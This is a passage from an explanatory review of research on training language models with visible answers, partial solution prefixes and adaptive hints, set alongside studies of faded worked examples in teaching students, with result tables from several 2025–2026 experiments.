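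Part of the gap comes from the amount of training. Solutions written with a worked solution in view were shorter, with a median of 1,868 tokens against 3,105, so six passes through them gave the model less text to learn from. Xu therefore also trained that copy for ten passes, which roughly evened out the amount of text. He then repeated the experiment with a second set of solutions written by the model. These comparisons used a different set of new two-step questions, with values that did occur in training:

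| Solutions | Passes with worked solutions | Rule sheet only (%) | Sheet and worked solution (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 6 | 59.0 | 34.7 | 24.3 |
| First set | 10 | 59.0 | 42.7 | 16.3 |
| Second set | 6 | 45.8 | 31.2 | 14.6 |
| Second set | 10 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 6.2 |

The copies that learned from the rule sheet alone had six passes in every row. The last gap could easily be due to chance. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size with equal amounts of text is uncertain. All of these results come from one small model and one invented subject.

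The model in this experiment wasn't asked to reach a given answer, so training can do harm without that request. One sign of dependence is that the copies trained with worked solutions mentioned a worked solution or a rule sheet in 76% to 85% of their answers, although the test provided neither. They also wrote longer answers to the two-step questions, with a median of 8,837 tokens compared with 4,744. Xu calculates that they used 2.6 times as many tokens per correct answer, so they needed more compute in use even though their training took less.

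### When the solution adds reasoning and when it removes it

The length of the rewritten solutions helps to reconcile these results. DAIL's versions were four times as long as the human solutions, because the model added steps that the experts had skipped. In the three studies that found harm, seeing the answer or the solution shortened the model's text, by about 26% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, 40% in Xu's and more than 80% in Kim and colleagues'. Length alone doesn't explain the harm. When Lee and colleagues cut the solutions written without the answer to the length of those written with it, the trained model still scored 95.0%. But a shorter text is a sign that the model is no longer working out some steps, and working them out may be what a learner needs to practice.

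Whether there is any searching and checking to lose depends largely on the model's pass rate. Lee and colleagues used only problems that the model had also solved without seeing the answer, and Xu's model could solve all of its practice questions from the rule sheet. In both cases the developer already had correct solutions with all the searching and checking left in, and replaced them with worse ones written with the answer visible. In DAIL, the model had failed all 32 attempts at each problem, so there was no unaided solution to replace. This agrees with the earlier finding that demonstrations help on questions a model never solves and can do harm on those it sometimes solves.

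Some kinds of help can still lower a model's score, however, even when they are given on problems with a low pass rate. Lee and colleagues also tried the *STaR* recipe, in which the model sees the answer only for problems it has failed. Adding these solutions to the model's unaided ones lowered its score on MATH-500 by 4.0 points, and a weaker model's by 1.5. Mendes and colleagues had a similar result when they showed their model only the final answer. A model seems to need the method as well as the answer for problems it can't solve, and an instruction to derive each step. The studies aren't fully comparable, because the clearest gains from DAIL were in pass@128, while Lee and colleagues measured single attempts.

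New facts are a different case. According to Xu, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports an experiment in which a model learned facts from articles. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly when the copy guiding its training saw only the article, and 89% when that copy also saw a worked answer to the question. A model can't work out by reasoning who won an election or when a storm hit, so a visible answer takes away no reasoning that the model would need later. It also shows the guiding copy which sentence of a long article matters. This explanation fits the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which found no clear loss on multiple-choice questions, and the success of self-distillation on a few fixed types of chemistry question.

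Sometimes a developer must start from an answer, for example when a stronger model's provider hides its reasoning and releases only its replies. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a separate model to write the missing reasoning. This generator learns from 10,000 conversations in which a model from the student's family reasoned without knowing the answer in advance. It sees the question and the answer and learns to reproduce that reasoning in its natural form. Another model estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine, averaging 54% for the generated traces and 66% for real ones. These estimates measure only how authentic the reasoning looks, so they don't show whether it is sound. A simple further check would be to count how often the generated traces state the answer near the beginning, since in the experiments by Lee and colleagues this predicted most of the harm before any training.

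## Giving part of the solution and withdrawing it

A teacher can also show part of a solution and leave the rest to the student. In fading, the first problem comes with its full solution, the next leaves out the last step, and later ones leave out more until the student solves a whole problem alone. For example, if the task is to add up the solutions of equations like |2x − 5| = 9, a student might first read a complete answer. The next problem gives both solutions, and the student only has to add them. The one after that gives the two cases, and the student has to solve them and add the results. Reducing help as the student's skill grows fits the expertise reversal effect.

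### Fading in students

In *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier compared fading with the usual alternation of full examples and similar problems in one classroom and two laboratory experiments. Students who got faded examples did better on problems like those they had practiced. Removing steps from last to first worked better than removing them from first to last. Part of the benefit seemed to come from students making fewer errors while they learned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failing is useful in itself.

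The benefit of fading did not reliably extend to problems of a different kind. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, therefore added prompts that asked students to name the principle behind each worked step. In two experiments, combining fading with these prompts improved performance on both similar and different problems, with medium to large effects and no extra time. Research on engineering students by Reisslein and colleagues suggested that the advantage of fading might not extend to electrical circuits.

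Most early studies removed one more worked step with each new example, as *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning* points out, and did not examine how fast to withdraw the help. A computer tutor can set the pace for each student because it continually estimates what the student knows. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) used such a tutor in one laboratory and one classroom experiment. The tutor replaced worked steps with steps for the student to solve once the student's explanations showed that they understood the examples. Overall, students learned most with this adaptive fading, less with a fixed schedule, and least when they solved every problem themselves with the tutor's help.

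### Prefixes and hints in reinforcement learning

The counterpart in RL is to put a hint or the beginning of a reference solution into the prompt. The model writes the rest, and the grader scores the final answer. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, whereas a model trained on a rewritten solution learns to reproduce all of it. A prefix supplies the first steps and leaves the last ones to the learner, which is also the order that worked better for students.

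If a hint raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.2, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rises from 0.8% to 83%. A hint can also help too much, because the model learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed.

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a solution with two halves to explain why giving a model part of the solution reduces the number of attempts it needs. If the model gets each half right one time in 30, it completes the whole solution about once in 900 attempts. Given the first half, it succeeds about once in 30. The argument assumes that the model could sometimes write the first half on its own.

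The main risk is therefore that skill learned with the help won't carry over to the problem without it. A model that always stops at x = 7 is missing only one step, which is to look for a second case. If the prefix ends with the "or" that opens that case, the model can finish the solution and earn the reward without ever learning to look for it.

### Shorter prefixes as training goes on

Li and colleagues tested fading on Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. From 220,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, they kept the 26,000 that a weaker model solved at most once in eight attempts. In the main run, the model saw the first half of each solution for 100 training steps and the first quarter for another 1,900. No test included any help:

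| Help during 2,000 steps of RL | Average on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.1 |
| No prefixes | 60.4 |
| First half throughout | 60.3 |
| First half, then first quarter | 63.3 |

Using long prefixes throughout training was no better than using none. With shorter prefixes after step 100, the model scored 2.8 points higher than without help, and it needed only 1,100 steps to reach 61.1%. It may also have become able to solve new problems, since the number it failed in all 32 attempts fell from five to two on the 2024 AIME and from six to three on the 2025 AIME.

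The two prefix schedules also differed in their problems, so this result supports fading less strongly than it seems to. Li and colleagues used a problem only if the model, given the prefix, solved it in at most four of eight attempts. This left 1,853 problems with the longer prefixes and 10,653 with the shorter ones. The run that shortened its prefixes therefore had far more problems to learn from, which could explain much of its lead.

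The shorter prefixes also helped little. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 14.6% of the 26,000 problems when given no prefix, 12.1% when given the first quarter of the solution, and 0.5% when given the first half. Most of the run was therefore similar to practice without prefixes, which may be why Li and colleagues saw no further gain when they added a third stage with no prefix.

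### Mixing helped and bare problems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, keep the help fixed. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed in all of 128 attempts. For each one they looked for the shortest prefix of a human solution that allowed the model to succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts included this prefix, and the other half gave the same problems without it. These are the scores on the training problems with no prefix:

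| Training | One attempt (%) | 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the prefix and the model's own successful completion | 5.1 | 24.5 |
| RL on bare problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| RL on bare and prefixed problems | 15.5 | 42.5 |

The model learned much more from the human solutions when it used them as a starting point than when it copied them, even though it almost never solved these problems alone. This result counts against the simplest version of the prediction that a low pass rate favors demonstrations. It agrees with Mendes and colleagues' finding that SFT on expert solutions harms post-trained models.

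Prefixes helped more when the training set also contained 1,000 easier problems. The single-attempt score on the hard problems was then 14.0% with prefixes and 2.2% without. Qu and colleagues attribute the low score without prefixes to RL's tendency to keep improving the model on problems it already solves, at the expense of those it doesn't. In this setting, prefixes also raised the score on HMMT 2025, a hard competition outside the training set, from 37.0% to 40.5%, but hardly changed the score on the 2025 AIME.

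Qu and colleagues never shortened the prefixes during training, so their results show that what a model learns with help can carry over to problems without help, even when the help isn't gradually withdrawn. They did not test whether training also needed the half of the prompts that had no prefix.

### When the skill carries over

Qu and colleagues attribute the carry-over to what the model does after the prefix. A reasoning model often goes back to check the given steps and works some of them out again, so it practices from points near the start of the problem that it might also reach without help. To test this explanation, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them, and its solutions without prefixes had less in common with the human ones.

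Training with prefixes may transfer especially well to problems without them when the model wrote the prefixes itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) collected a model's rare successes on hard problems and used their beginnings as prefixes. Training only on prefixed problems also improved the model's performance on unprefixed ones, where it often used strategies different from those in the prefixes. The method reached the same training reward twice as fast as SFT followed by RL, even counting the computation needed to find the successes.

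Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a successful attempt depends on its hint:

reliance = log p(attempt | question and hint) − log p(attempt | question).

Averaged over successful attempts, it gives a lower bound:

pass rate without the hint ≥ pass rate with the hint · exp(−reliance).

If the pass rate with a hint is 20% and the reliance is 1, the model must already solve the problem without the hint at least 7.4% of the time. With a reliance of 5.3, that minimum is only 0.1%. A hint like "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the model might have thought of itself, so it should produce less reliance than a hint that writes out the factors.

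The bound applies only to the current model and doesn't predict what it will learn from the attempt. Any hint that raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 20% must also have a reliance of at least 5.3, so the guarantee is weakest for the problems that most need help. Reliance is still useful for choosing between hints that raise the pass rate by similar amounts. Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints in response to the learner's failed attempts, and rewarded it for hints that led to mixed results with low reliance. Learners trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO or earlier kinds of hint.

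### A teacher that revises the help

In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a teacher model, GPT-5.5, decide what help to give a student model. Every 10 training steps, the teacher reviews the student's success rates and some of its attempts to diagnose what goes wrong. It then writes strategies for whole classes of task and, in mathematics, also sets the length of each problem's prefix. It tests each new strategy with the current student on held-out tasks before using it.

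In one test environment, a text game about household chores called ALFWorld, the student kept trying to heat things with the coffee machine or the stove, when only the microwave works. The teacher wrote a strategy saying so, and withdrew it four updates later. Over the next 10 steps, the student succeeded in 51% of heating attempts with the strategy and 16% without it. By the next update, its success without help had risen from 6% to 17%. But on cleaning tasks, where the strategy had stayed the same, success without help rose from 22% to 47%, so ordinary practice probably accounts for part of the improvement in heating.

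The ablations, all on ALFWorld, show that help can also do harm:

| Help during training | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary RL) | 86.7 |
| Revised every 10 steps, in at most half of the groups | 93.9 |
| Revised every 10 steps, in every group | 86.0 |
| Revised without testing the strategies first | 79.8 |
| Fixed strategies from an earlier project | 78.6 |

A student that always had help did no better than one that never had any, probably because it never practiced under test conditions. The arithmetic of mixed groups can't explain this result, since it implies that help should be useful whenever it brings the pass rate closer to one half. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* reports a similar result, in which an agent got worse when it also practiced every task with extra information.

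The last row is weaker evidence against fixed help, because the strategies were written for a different student. In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues copied the student at several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained each copy for 20 more steps with the revised help, the previous help or no help. The revised help worked best every time. This shows that revision is useful over short periods in one environment, though a good schedule planned in advance might have made similar changes.

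### Adaptive and fixed schedules at equal compute

In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used the same student model as Li and colleagues and started from the same problems and prefixes. The average prefix grew from 29% to 34% of the solution during the first 100 steps, then shrank to 27%. At step 100, for example, the teacher added 20 percentage points to short prefixes on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and removed 10 points where all eight had succeeded.

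| Schedule for Nemotron-1.5B | Steps | Average on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 2,000 | 60.4 |
| Fixed (*QuestA*) | 1,100 | 61.1 |
| Fixed (*QuestA*) | 2,000 | 63.3 |
| Adaptive (*AutoScaffold*) | 350 | 62.4 |

The adaptive run passed the fixed schedule's intermediate score in about a third as many steps, but the fixed schedule reached the highest score. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two after the same number of steps. The adaptive run also used problems from both stages from the start and added written advice about common mistakes, so its speed may not come from the way it adjusted the prefixes.

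Counting training steps also leaves out the time spent testing the proposed advice. This took an average of 21 minutes per update, or about 12 hours over a run of 350 steps, on the same processors that trained the student. The calls to GPT-5.5 cost only about $6, but they rely on a model far more capable than the student.

Simple rules may capture much of the benefit. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes its own hints at several levels of strength, and fixed rules choose the level based on its recent results. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this method averaged 70.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 70.1% for *AutoScaffold* and 68.7% for ordinary RL. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) adjusts the revealed share of the solution separately for each problem. It succeeded on an artificial task where both SFT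 and RL failed, but it helped little when the base model had apparently memorized much of the task.

There is no good evidence yet that adaptive schedules beat well-chosen fixed ones at equal compute. Researchers could test this by recording the prefix lengths and advice that a teacher gives one student, then replaying them to a fresh copy of that student with the same data and number of steps. If the second copy did just as well, the schedule itself would explain the benefit, and later runs could reuse it without a teacher. Training a third copy on a simple fixed schedule would show whether the recorded one was worth finding.

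### How much of this is fading

Of the findings on students, the benefit of partly worked solutions probably carries over best to language models. Giving a model part of a solution directly addresses its lack of successful attempts, and this reasoning assumes nothing about working memory. In several independent experiments, the method has also improved results on problems given without any of the solution. Because the model writes the rest of the solution itself, the method avoids much of the harm that comes from copying unfamiliar text.

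The gradual withdrawal that gives fading its name has less support. Qu and colleagues got good results with fixed prefixes, and in the other two mathematics experiments the average prefix still covered about a quarter of the solution at the end. In all the successful methods, the model does much of its practice with little or no help. The order may matter less for a model than for a student, because a model can practice with and without help in the same update, while a student moves through one sequence of examples and has to get the help first.
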